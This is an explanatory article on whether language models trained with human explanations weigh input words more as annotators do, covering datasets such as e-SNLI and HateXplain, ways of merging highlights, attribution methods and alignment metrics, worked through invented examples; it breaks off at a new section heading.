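# Whether language models informed by human explanations weigh words more as people do

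## What the comparison asks and the terms it needs

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a sentence from a film review. Most people would justify labelling the sentence "A dull plot but superb acting" positive by picking the words "superb" and "acting". Two language models can both label it positive and still weigh its words differently. In the invented figures below, each model's column gives each word's share of the influence on the model's output, whether the word pushed towards the label or away from it.

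| Word | Marked by a person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| dull | no | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| plot | no | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| but | no | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| superb | yes | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| acting | yes | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Model A depends mostly on the words the person marked. Half of the influence on Model B's answer comes from "but", perhaps because most sentences with "but" in its training data ended with praise. The two models give the same answer on this sentence, but they probably would not on "A clever plot but dreadful acting".

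Since at least 2007, researchers have tried to steer text classifiers by giving them people's explanations along with the labels. A controlled comparison can show whether this changes how a model weighs words. One copy of a model, the uninformed model, learns a task from labelled examples alone. Another copy, the explanation-informed model, has the same architecture (the design of the network) and learns the same task from the same labelled examples, but also receives human explanations. A researcher computes word importances for both copies in the same way and checks whether the informed model's importances are closer than the uninformed model's to those that people's explanations imply.

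The architecture has to stay fixed because different networks learn to rely on different cues from the same data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied two text models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on the same sentence pairs. They edited surface cues out of the sentences, kept the meaning that mattered for the label, and checked whether the model's probability for the label associated with each cue fell. The test confirmed that BERT depended on nine of ten cues and RoBERTa on six. Training also involves random choices, so two runs of the same procedure produce somewhat different models. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, therefore trained each version of their classifier fifteen times and used the agreement among uninformed copies to estimate how much difference to expect from chance alone.

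### Why the weighing of words matters

Much of the research uses natural language inference, a task in which the model must decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" entails "A man is touching a truck". This pair comes from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which added human explanations to an existing dataset of about 570,000 pairs.

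A model can label many of those pairs correctly without comparing the two sentences. Camburu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model saw only the second sentence of each pair and still chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions, so a model can use them to predict the label. In MNLI, another large dataset of sentence pairs, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs containing "never" as for pairs without it. They add that such a figure describes the data, and that only a test on a trained model can show whether the model uses the word.

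Shortcuts of this sort raise accuracy as long as new data resemble the training data. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested this with images of handwritten digits, adding a grey patch to a corner of each. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on the patched images reached 99.6% accuracy on them but 55% on the test images. A network of the same design, trained and tested on the images without patches, scored 96% on its test images. They also describe a medical case from 2015, in which a model for predicting hospital readmission associated asthma with lower risk in pneumonia patients. Asthma raises the risk, but the patients with asthma in the records had done better because they had received better care.

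Ross and colleagues call a model "right for the right reasons" if its implicit rules generalise well and match what experts know about the problem. A high score on familiar data does not establish this. Researchers who work on text therefore often also test models on out-of-domain data, which comes from a different source but involves the same task, such as restaurant reviews for a model trained on film reviews.

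Human explanations are one proposed remedy. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, say the aim is for a model to rely on cues like those people would use, in the hope that it will generalise better and depend less on accidental patterns. They note that researchers still dispute whether one popular version of the remedy changes a model's decision process at all. Explanations also take time to collect. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, cite a study in which annotators took twice as long to choose a label and mark the relevant words as to choose the label alone.

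### Highlights, written explanations and attributions

People explain labels in two main formats. A highlight is the set of input words a person marks as the reason for a label, like "superb" and "acting" above. Many papers call this a rationale. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, prefer "highlight" because "rationale" suggests human-like intention when applied to a machine's output.

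A written explanation is a reason given in a person's own words. In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, a white race dog runs on a track in one sentence and around his yard in the other. The pair is labeled a contradiction, and the written explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." The input doesn't contain that fact, so highlighting words in the input could not express it. Hartmann and Sonntag point out that a highlight shows only which parts of the input matter.

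For the model, the comparison uses attributions. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attribution gives each token a score estimating how much it influenced the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define this formally in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a network F, the attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). They measure each contribution relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of information, because people also assign blame by imagining a situation without the supposed cause.

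The many procedures for computing such scores can disagree about the same model and sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that when an attribution looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. Likewise, a poor match with human highlights may mean that the model weighs words differently than people do, or that the method misreports how the model weighs them.

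To compare a model with people, a researcher converts people's highlights or written explanations into an importance score for each token. These scores are the human reference, and an alignment score measures how well the model's attributions match it. Here "alignment" means only this match, although elsewhere in AI research it often refers to a system's goals or values.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

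It is easy to read too much into a closer match with the human reference. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of a model explanation: plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a separate text generator that has learned from human explanations may produce very convincing reasons for a classifier's output, with no guarantee that they have anything to do with the classifier.

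Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that colours the words of a text by their supposed importance. It colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People who trust the model more when the colouring looks sensible will make better decisions, because the colouring depends on whether the answer is correct, but they will learn nothing about which words the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement can measure only plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness.

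The same limit applies to agreement with highlights. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) state in *ERASER*, a benchmark of datasets with human highlights, that such agreement shows plausibility but does not establish that the model relied on the highlighted words. Most automatic tests of faithfulness instead delete or alter the supposedly important words and measure how much the output changes. An alignment score therefore mainly measures plausibility. It is evidence of how the model uses words only to the extent that the attributions are faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies what it explains.

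*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) applies the distinction to large language models that write out their reasons, because a coherent reason does not identify the source of a decision. The paper adds evidence that people have a similar problem. In some experiments, participants gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated. A highlight therefore records the justification a person offers, which may differ from what led that person to the label. Highlights can still serve as a reference for human-like importance, but they are a limited record of human thinking.

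### Three ways of informing a model

"Giving a model explanations" can mean several things. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, sort the methods with a formula for ordinary training. Given inputs X and labels Y, training looks for the parameters θ (the adjustable numbers inside the network) with the highest probability, where

p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ).

The factor p(Y | X, θ) is higher for parameters that predict the labels well. The factor p(θ), called the prior, gives some parameters more weight than others for reasons other than the labels. An explanation can shape the prior, be added to Y as another target to predict, or be added to the input X.

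Hase and Bansal show that these roles can be interchangeable in very simple models. In a regression with one variable, a teacher can lead the student to any chosen estimate either by adding a data point or by changing the prior. They do not extend the proof to neural language models, where the three routes act on different parts of the process, so evidence about one route may not apply to another. Hartmann and Sonntag also found almost no studies that directly compared different ways of using explanations.

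Explanation regularisation, which works through the prior, adds a penalty to training. Ferreira and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

L = L_cls + λ · L_expl.

Here L_cls penalises wrong labels, L_expl penalises the distance between the model's attributions and the human highlights, and λ sets the strength of the second penalty. This approach looks the most likely to raise the alignment score because it acts directly on what the comparison measures, but it also makes a high score harder to interpret. Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining them should bring that behaviour closer to what experts know. If the explanations are not faithful, the model can satisfy the penalty by changing its attributions while its answers still depend on other words. Ferreira and colleagues therefore distinguish the guided attribution,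 which comes from the method that the penalty trains, from independent attributions, which come from methods not used in training and serve as a check.

Written explanations can instead serve as training text, which the model learns to produce along with the label. One of the networks that Camburu and colleagues built feeds a single representation of the two sentences to both a label classifier and a text generator. The training objective has no term for word importances. The attributions may shift if writing good explanations requires the network to process the right words and the classifier uses the same processing. But the network may also learn to write explanations without changing how it chooses labels, which concerns Hase and Bansal. An alignment score therefore tests for an indirect effect of this training.

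Explanations can also go into the input. The phrase "explanation-informed model" comes from *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020), where it referred only to models that receive an explanation next to the example they must classify. The wider sense covers any model that received human explanations in training or in its input. An explanation next to the example may disclose the answer. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on written explanations alone, without the sentences they explained, and it predicted the correct label in 96.83% of test cases. A model given such text can often classify correctly without weighing the original words as a person would, and an attribution method will assign some of the influence to the added words.

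With large language models, the explanations usually go into the prompt, attached to a few worked examples that precede the new case. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) compared prompts with and without them. The model's parameters are the same in both conditions, so any change in word importance must come from how the model processes the longer prompt. The model's own explanation can influence the label only if the model writes it before the label, but the human explanations in the worked examples affect the label in either order.

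## Choosing the human reference

A single model's alignment score can vary widely with the texts and highlights used to compute it. Ferreira and colleagues scored the same uninformed sentiment classifier on three datasets. They used the attention weights in the network's last layer as attributions; these weights govern how much information the network draws from each token. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect match, the classifier scored 35.6 on snippets from film reviews, 51.9 on reviews of local businesses and 70.0 on full-length film reviews. With a gradient-based method, the scores ranged only from 50.7 to 58.1. Differences between the texts may explain some of this variation, but the highlights also had very different origins.

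### How the highlights came about

Camburu and colleagues recruited 6,325 crowd workers for e-SNLI. Workers saw a pair of sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, and then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. One worker explained each training pair, and three explained each pair in the validation and test sets. Workers had to highlight at least one word in the first sentence for entailment pairs and at least one in each sentence for contradiction pairs. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the second sentence. A model has to read both sentences to recognise a neutral pair properly, but comparing it with these highlights penalises any importance it gives to the first.

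The usual dataset for hate speech is *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020). Three crowd workers labelled each of its roughly 20,000 social media posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. If most of them chose one of the two negative labels, two or three workers highlighted the words that justified it. They highlighted about 5.5 tokens on average, and posts in the dataset average 23. Normal posts have no highlights, so researchers have to choose a reference for them. *HateXplain* gives every token in a normal post the same score. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate speech dataset in three languages, gives every token in a harmless post a zero. Equal scores reward a model for spreading importance evenly across the tokens. If every score is zero, a ranking measure has no order to compare with the model's.

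Labelling errors carry over to the highlights. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) examined 597 HateXplain test posts on which their model disagreed with the dataset. Two researchers judged 335 of them (56%) problematic. Some posts with derogatory language about a group were labelled "normal" and therefore had no highlights. Because the researchers reviewed only disagreements, the 56% is not a reliable estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset.

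The highlights for full-length film reviews are older and come from *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007). One of the three researchers highlighted 1,800 reviews whose labels were already known. Under the guidelines, annotators were to mark the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, or not to see it. They did not have to mark everything and could skim plot summaries. The researcher marked between eight and nine passages per review on average.

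The Stanford Sentiment Treebank consists of short snippets from film reviews, divided by grammar into nested phrases, with a sentiment score from −2 to 2 for every word and phrase. It has no human highlights, so Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, derive highlights from these scores by a rule. Starting with the whole snippet and working down, the rule selects a phrase if its score is further from zero than the score of anything inside it. For example, if "superb" scores 1.5, "acting" 0 and "superb acting" 1.8, the rule highlights both words because the phrase has a more extreme score than either. If the whole snippet has the most extreme score, the rule highlights all of it. The rule ignores whether a score is positive or negative, so "dull plot" could be highlighted in a positive snippet.

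These highlights therefore record which phrases carry strong sentiment. Nobody asked the annotators why a whole snippet was positive or negative. When Carton and colleagues tested how well a model could label texts from the highlighted words alone, they rated the highlights strong for the full-length reviews and poor for the treebank.

### How much of the text is highlighted

The share of highlighted tokens differs greatly between datasets. The e-SNLI figure below comes from *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), and the figures for the treebank and the film reviews come from Herrewijnen and colleagues. The two studies give different figures for HateXplain.

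| Dataset | Source of the highlights | Share of tokens highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment treebank | rule applied to phrase scores | 0.46 |
| HateXplain | two or three crowd workers per post | 0.43 or 0.19 |
| e-SNLI | one crowd worker per training pair, three per test pair | 0.21 |
| Full-length film reviews | mostly one researcher | 0.06 |

The higher HateXplain figure is from Herrewijnen and colleagues, who counted every word that any annotator marked and trained on texts with highlights. Kamp and colleagues kept the normal posts, which have no highlights, and this probably explains much of the difference. The unit of counting also affects the figures. Carton and colleagues split texts at spaces instead of into model tokens and got 35% for the treebank and 11% for the film reviews.

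Dense highlights leave models little room to differ. A model that spread its importance evenly over a treebank snippet would place 46% of it on highlighted words, so a model that placed all of it there would score only about twice as high. In a long film review, an even spread would place 6% on highlighted words, and a perfect model would score almost 17 times as high. Measures that compare the ranks of highlighted and other words, such as AUC, correct for this difference in chance level, but they can't be computed when every word is highlighted. Herrewijnen and colleagues removed 379 treebank snippets for this reason. In many more snippets, the few unmarked words are mostly words like "the" and "of", which a model can rank low without help from explanations.

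The share of words that people highlight also varies between labels. In e-SNLI, Carton and colleagues found that it was close to 40% for entailment pairs but only 16% for neutral pairs. An average over all labels can therefore hide a change that affects only one label.

Researchers who train a model's attention towards highlights must also turn yes-or-no marks into scores that sum to one. Take "I hate this movie" with only "hate" highlighted. Ferreira and colleagues divide each mark by the number of marks, which would give "hate" a score of 1 and the other words 0. Herrewijnen and colleagues use the softmax function, which turns the marks m₁, …, mₙ into scores

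rᵢ = exp(mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ).

"Hate" now gets 0.48 and each other word 0.17, so more than half of the importance goes to words the annotator didn't mark. In a review with 33 of 489 tokens marked, the unmarked tokens would get about 84%. Mathew and colleagues counter this by dividing each mark by a temperature τ before applying the function. With τ = 0.2, "hate" rises to 0.98.

### Merging annotators who disagree

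People who agree on a label often highlight different words. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, measured the overlap between annotators as the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked. The overlap was 0.35 in HateXplain and 0.67 in a Portuguese dataset with two expert annotators per comment. Agreement depends partly on the procedure, and it rose when the *X-MuTeST* team held extra guidance sessions and had annotators mark the texts again. These steps make a reference more consistent, but some of the consistency may come from the instructions.

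There are four common ways to merge several people's highlights. The union keeps every word that anyone marked, the intersection keeps only the words that everyone marked, and the majority vote keeps the words that more than half marked. A soft reference gives each word a score equal to the fraction of annotators who marked it. Suppose three people explain why "A dull plot but superb acting" is positive. One marks "superb", another marks "superb" and "acting", and the third marks "but", "superb" and "acting". The table applies each merging rule to the invented Models A and B from the previous section. The last two columns give the share of each model's importance that falls on the reference words. In the bottom row, each word's share is weighted by its soft score.

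| Merging rule | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | but, superb, acting | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Majority vote | superb, acting | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Intersection | superb | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Soft scores | but 0.33, superb 1.00, acting 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

When the human reference is the union of the annotators' marks, a single annotator's mark on "but" makes Model B look nearly as human-like as Model A. The gap between the models is more than three times as wide when the reference is the majority vote.

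A broad reference can still be useful for training. Kamp and colleagues trained four small language models on HateXplain with both the union and the intersection of the words annotators marked, and the models mostly gained more from the union. The researchers conclude that words that only some annotators marked carry useful information, and that a single strict annotator may leave out too much.

*Disagreeing Rationales* extends this comparison to soft references. Muscato and colleagues used two existing training methods. One is explanation regularisation, with attention as the guided attribution. The other teaches the model to fill in hidden parts of the highlights before it learns to predict labels. They trained models with each method on hard references (the majority vote), soft references, and intermediate ones such as the union. They then scored the models' attention with hard measures,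 which compare the selected words with the human selection, and soft measures, which use the scores of all words.

They conclude that softer references generally score better on both kinds of measure, but the individual results are mixed. With the attention penalty on HateXplain, the best soft version raised the word overlap score from 0.651 to 0.681 and the ranking score from 0.753 to 0.798. Another soft version, which penalised mismatches differently, reached only 0.474 and 0.725. On the Portuguese comments, the hard reference did best on both measures, with 0.745 and 0.831 against 0.655 and 0.814 for the best soft version. The measures can also move in opposite directions. With the fill-in method on HateXplain, a soft reference raised one overlap score from 0.141 to 0.498 but lowered the ranking score from 0.745 to 0.435.

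These numbers are hard to attribute to the highlights for three reasons. The soft versions generally used soft labels as well, so two things changed at once. Each result comes from one fixed random seed, which makes differences of a few hundredths unreliable. The study also examined only attention, which Muscato and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect how a model decides. In one of their examples, three annotators marked six, eight and five words in the same post. The model with the hard reference selected exactly the six words that a majority had marked, and the model with the soft reference selected all nine that anyone had marked. In that case, at least, each model's selection seemed to reflect a particular way of merging the annotators' highlights.

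### The same words for different reasons

Annotators can highlight exactly the same words for different reasons. In *LITEX*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, each with three highlights and three written explanations for the same label. In one pair, two annotators highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Annotators also sometimes highlight different words but give essentially the same explanation.

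To measure how common this is, Hong and colleagues sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning, logical conflict and factual knowledge. In 61.2% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one kind. The share was highest for entailment, at 78%. Two annotators who sorted a separate sample agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Splitting some long explanations into parts may have raised the 61.2% slightly, because one person's answer could count as two kinds. However, the splitting added only 102 items to the original 3,006.

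The kind of reasoning also affects how much people highlight. Explanations based on sentence structure came with the longest highlights. Those that pointed to something missing from the first sentence came with almost no highlighted words in that sentence. This is at least partly due to the e-SNLI rules, since most of these explanations are for neutral pairs, where workers could not highlight the first sentence.

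When models are compared, a higher alignment score is therefore evidence about which words matter to a model, but little evidence about how the model combines them. An informed model could match the highlight "sweatshirt, tank top" perfectly because it had learned that two different garments usually signal a contradiction. Written explanations capture more of the reasoning, but researchers must first convert them into token scores, either by finding the words an explanation shares with the input or by using a trained model.

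### Valid evidence outside the highlight

A highlight may show enough evidence for a label without showing all of it. In one of Carton and colleagues' examples, a Wikipedia comment contains two insults, and the annotator highlighted only one. Deleting the highlighted insult changed the model's probability for "personal attack" by 0.001, because the other insult was still there. A model that relied on the unhighlighted insult would be using good evidence, but its attributions would count as a mismatch with the annotator's highlight.

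Zaidan and colleagues had four people highlight passages in the same sample of film reviews. The least thorough annotator marked 5.0 passages per review, and 80% of them overlapped with passages the most thorough had marked. The most thorough marked 11.4 per review, and only 40% of them overlapped with the least thorough annotator's. If a model made exactly the same choices as the most thorough annotator, about 60% of its passages would count as errors when scored against the least thorough annotator's. Most of these extra passages were probably reasonable, since 75% of the most thorough annotator's passages were also marked by at least one of the other three.

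Carton and colleagues list the treebank and e-SNLI among the datasets whose highlights should be complete, and the film reviews among those whose highlights need not be. This is doubtful for e-SNLI, because Camburu and colleagues encouraged workers to cover every relevant element but accepted explanations that gave only one for neutral and contradictory pairs. DeYoung and colleagues dealt with incomplete highlights by collecting new ones for the test items of some datasets, with all the supporting evidence marked.

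### Which reference suits which question

The majority vote or the intersection is the better reference for testing whether a model uses the words that people find decisive, because several people marked each word. A model that scores low on such a reference may still have found other good evidence. Testing whether explanations have stopped a model from relying on shortcuts requires the union or, better still, highlights from annotators who were told to mark all the evidence. If the model gives weight to words outside that reference, this is more likely to be a real fault. For subjective labels such as "offensive", soft scores preserve the disagreement between annotators, and scoring one annotator against the others gives a reasonable upper limit for the score to expect from a model.

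Informed and uninformed models can differ most on long texts with sparse highlights, so the sentiment treebank should not be the only test. Scoring each label separately keeps densely highlighted labels from dominating the average. The comparison is also worth repeating with a merging rule not used in training. If the informed model's advantage disappears, the model may have learned mainly how many words the annotators tended to mark.

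## Computing a model's word importances and scoring the match

After choosing a human reference, a researcher computes both models' attributions and scores how well each set aligns with the reference. There are many methods for both steps, and the choice can greatly affect the result.

An attribution always concerns a particular output. Below, F(x) is a model's output for the label "positive" on the text x, either a probability or the raw score from which the model computes it.

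### Attention weights and attention rollout

Most models in recent experiments are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens' vectors, in proportions set by the attention weights. For each update, the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Each layer has several units, called heads, that do this in parallel. Classifiers such as BERT place a special marker at the start of the text and predict the label from the marker's final vector.

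Top-layer attention uses the weights from the last of these updates. If the last layer has H heads, and Aₕ(s, i) is the weight that head h gives to token i when it updates the start marker s, the attribution is the average over the heads:

aᵢ = (1/H) · Σₕ Aₕ(s, i).

This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the weights. But by the last layer, the vector at the position of "acting" may contain much information about "superb", so a high weight on that position does not show which of the two words mattered.

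Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the information back to the input words. Each layer adds the attention result to the token's old vector, so part of the information stays where it was. Rollout represents this by averaging the layer's attention matrix W with the identity matrix I, and then multiplies the layers together:

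A⁽ˡ⁾ = 0.5 · W⁽ˡ⁾ + 0.5 · I,  R = A⁽ᴸ⁾ · … · A⁽²⁾ · A⁽¹⁾.

The attribution of token i is the entry of R in the start marker's row and token i's column. For example, in the first layer of an invented two-layer network, "acting" gives 0.8 of its attention to "superb" and 0.2 to itself, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the start marker gives 0.1 of its attention to "superb" and 0.9 to "acting", so these are the words' top-layer attention scores. For rollout, the averaged first layer makes the vector for "acting" 0.4 "superb" and 0.6 "acting", and the averaged second layer makes the marker's vector 0.5 itself, 0.05 "superb" and 0.45 "acting". The rollout attributions are therefore almost equal, at 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.23 for "superb" and 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 for "acting".

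Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for plain attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage nearly disappeared on a sentiment classifier, where they used gradients as the comparison and found correlations of 0.09 for plain attention and 0.13 for rollout. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout only as a summary of how attention passes information along, not as a record of how the vectors change. In models that read strictly from left to right, as most large chatbots do, later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, so rollout favours the start of the text unless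 the researcher corrects for this.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast F changes when one of the input numbers changes slightly. Input-times-gradient multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

aᵢ = Σ_d x_id · ∂F/∂x_id,

where x_id is the d-th number in the embedding of token i. For a purely linear model without a constant term, these attributions add up exactly to the output. For a neural network they can be badly wrong, because the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Between x = 0 and x = 1 the function rises by 0.993, almost all of it early on. At x = 1 the curve is nearly flat, and input-times-gradient gives the input only 0.034. A model that is already very sure of its answer can underrate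 its best evidence in the same way.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids this by averaging the gradient over the whole route from a baseline x′ to the input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice, a program takes m equal steps along the route, computes the gradient at each and averages them. For text, it then adds up the results across the numbers in each token's embedding. As a check, the attributions should sum to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of this value, and recommend more steps if it is further off. In the example above, integrated gradients gives the full 0.993. Input-times-gradient is the same calculation with a baseline of zero and a single step.

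The usual baseline for text sets every embedding to zero. No real text has such embeddings, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that zero works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one reversed the sign of most features' importance scores for the same input. Comparing two models therefore requires the same baseline for both.

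### Removing words

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, measures what happens when words are missing. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Let N be the set of all n words and v(S) the model's expected output when it knows only the words in S. The attribution of word i is its average contribution over all the orders in which the words could arrive:

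aᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every subset of N that does not contain i. Suppose a model's probability of "positive" is 0.7 for "not bad", 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.5 for an empty text. Adding "not" to the empty text changes the output by −0.1, and adding it to "bad" changes it by +0.6, so "not" receives 0.25. For "bad" the two changes are −0.4 and +0.3, which gives −0.05. Together the words account for 0.20, exactly the difference between 0.7 and 0.5.

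A text of 30 words has over a billion subsets, so Kernel SHAP samples subsets and fits a linear regression to the model's outputs. For a text of n words, it gives a subset of k words the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. With these weights, the regression coefficients estimate the Shapley values, and would equal them if every subset were used. The older method LIME also fits a linear model to outputs for partly masked texts, but it chooses the weights heuristically, so its coefficients are generally not Shapley values. Both methods need only the model's outputs, but a sentence with half its words missing may mean nothing, and the model's output for it may be weak evidence of how the model processes normal text.

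### One layer or the whole network

Ferreira and colleagues call top-layer attention a local method because it covers a single layer. The other methods described so far are global because they follow influence through all the layers. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) uses another common meaning of these terms, in which a local explanation concerns one prediction and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. Every method in this section is local in that sense.

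Ferreira and colleagues also used two newer global methods. ALTI considers both the attention weights and the size of the vectors that attention passes along, and combines the layers much as rollout does. DecompX splits each vector into the parts that came from each input token and carries these parts through every component of the network, optionally including the final classifier.

The table also shows speeds from *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026), measured with BERT on a single machine. A signed method separates words that raise the output from words that lower it.

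| Method | What it covers | Signed | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | attention in the last layer | no | 19.2 |
| Attention rollout | attention in all layers | no | 15.4 |
| Input-times-gradient | whole network | yes | not measured |
| Integrated gradients | whole network | yes | 0.2 |
| SHAP | whole network | yes | 1.1 |
| LIME | whole network | yes | 0.1 |
| ALTI | attention blocks in all layers | no | not measured |
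| DecompX | whole network | only with the classifier | not measured |

A local method can miss a difference between two models that arises in the lower layers, or show a difference in the last layer that hardly affects the answer. Global methods are better suited to finding which words a model uses. In tests that deleted words or kept only the top-scoring ones, Ferreira and colleagues got the best results from ALTI and the two versions of DecompX. But these methods ran out of memory or took too long on full-length film reviews, so the researchers used attention, rollout and input-times-gradient there.

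### Scoring one sentence

This example reuses "A dull plot but superb acting", with the label "positive" and the highlights "superb" and "acting". The attributions below are invented. Each is the word's share of the total influence, which *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) computes as |aᵢ| / Σⱼ |aⱼ|. Using shares makes two models comparable even if one produces larger numbers throughout.

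| Word | Highlighted | Uninformed | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| dull | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| plot | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| but | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| superb | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| acting | 1 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen highlighted word has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one, with a tie counting as half. Two highlighted and four unhighlighted words make eight pairs. In the uninformed model, "superb" ranks above "A", "plot" and "but" and below "dull", which gives 3 points. "Acting" ranks above "A" and "plot", ties with "but" and ranks below "dull", which gives 2.5. The AUC is 5.5 / 8 = 0.69. In the informed model, both highlighted words rank above all four others, so the AUC is 8 / 8 = 1.00. A random order would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

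Recall at k is the share of the highlighted words that are among the k words with the highest attributions. The uninformed model's top two words are "dull" and "superb", so its recall at 2 is 1/2 = 0.5. The informed model's top two are "superb" and "acting", so its recall at 2 is 2/2 = 1.

Average precision goes down the ranking and records the precision, the share of highlighted words so far, each time the recall rises:

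AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ,

where Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at the n-th cut-off. For the uninformed model, recall reaches 0.5 at "superb", when one of the top two words is highlighted. It reaches 1 at the tie between "but" and "acting", when two of the top four are. The average precision is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.50. The informed model has a precision of 1 at both points and scores 1.00.

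Pearson correlation depends on the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. With mᵢ = 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other, and with bars for averages,

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[ Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)² ].

Here ā = 1/6 and m̄ = 1/3, and the squared deviations of the highlights sum to 1.333. For both models, the numerator of r is the share of attribution on highlighted words minus 1/3. The uninformed model's share is 0.40 and the squared deviations of its attributions sum to 0.0433, so r = (0.40 − 0.333) / √(0.0433 × 1.333) = 0.28. The informed model's share is 0.62 and its squared deviations sum to 0.0891, so r = (0.62 − 0.333) / √(0.0891 × 1.333) = 0.83.

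Token F1 compares a set of selected words with the highlighted set. If TP counts the selected words that people highlighted, FP the selected words that they did not, and FN the highlighted words that the selection missed, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

With the top two words selected, the uninformed model scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5 and the informed model scores 4 / 4 = 1.

IoU F1 compares whole passages. IoU stands for "intersection over union", the number of words that two passages share divided by the number that appear in either. A selected passage counts as correct if its IoU with a human passage reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, and the researcher computes F1 from the number of correct passages. The human passage here is "superb acting". The uninformed model selects two one-word passages, "dull" and "superb", and the second has an IoU of 0.5. If an IoU of 0.5 counts as correct,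 precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and IoU F1 is 0.67. If the IoU must exceed 0.5, IoU F1 is 0. The informed model scores 1 in both cases.

### Words that count against the label

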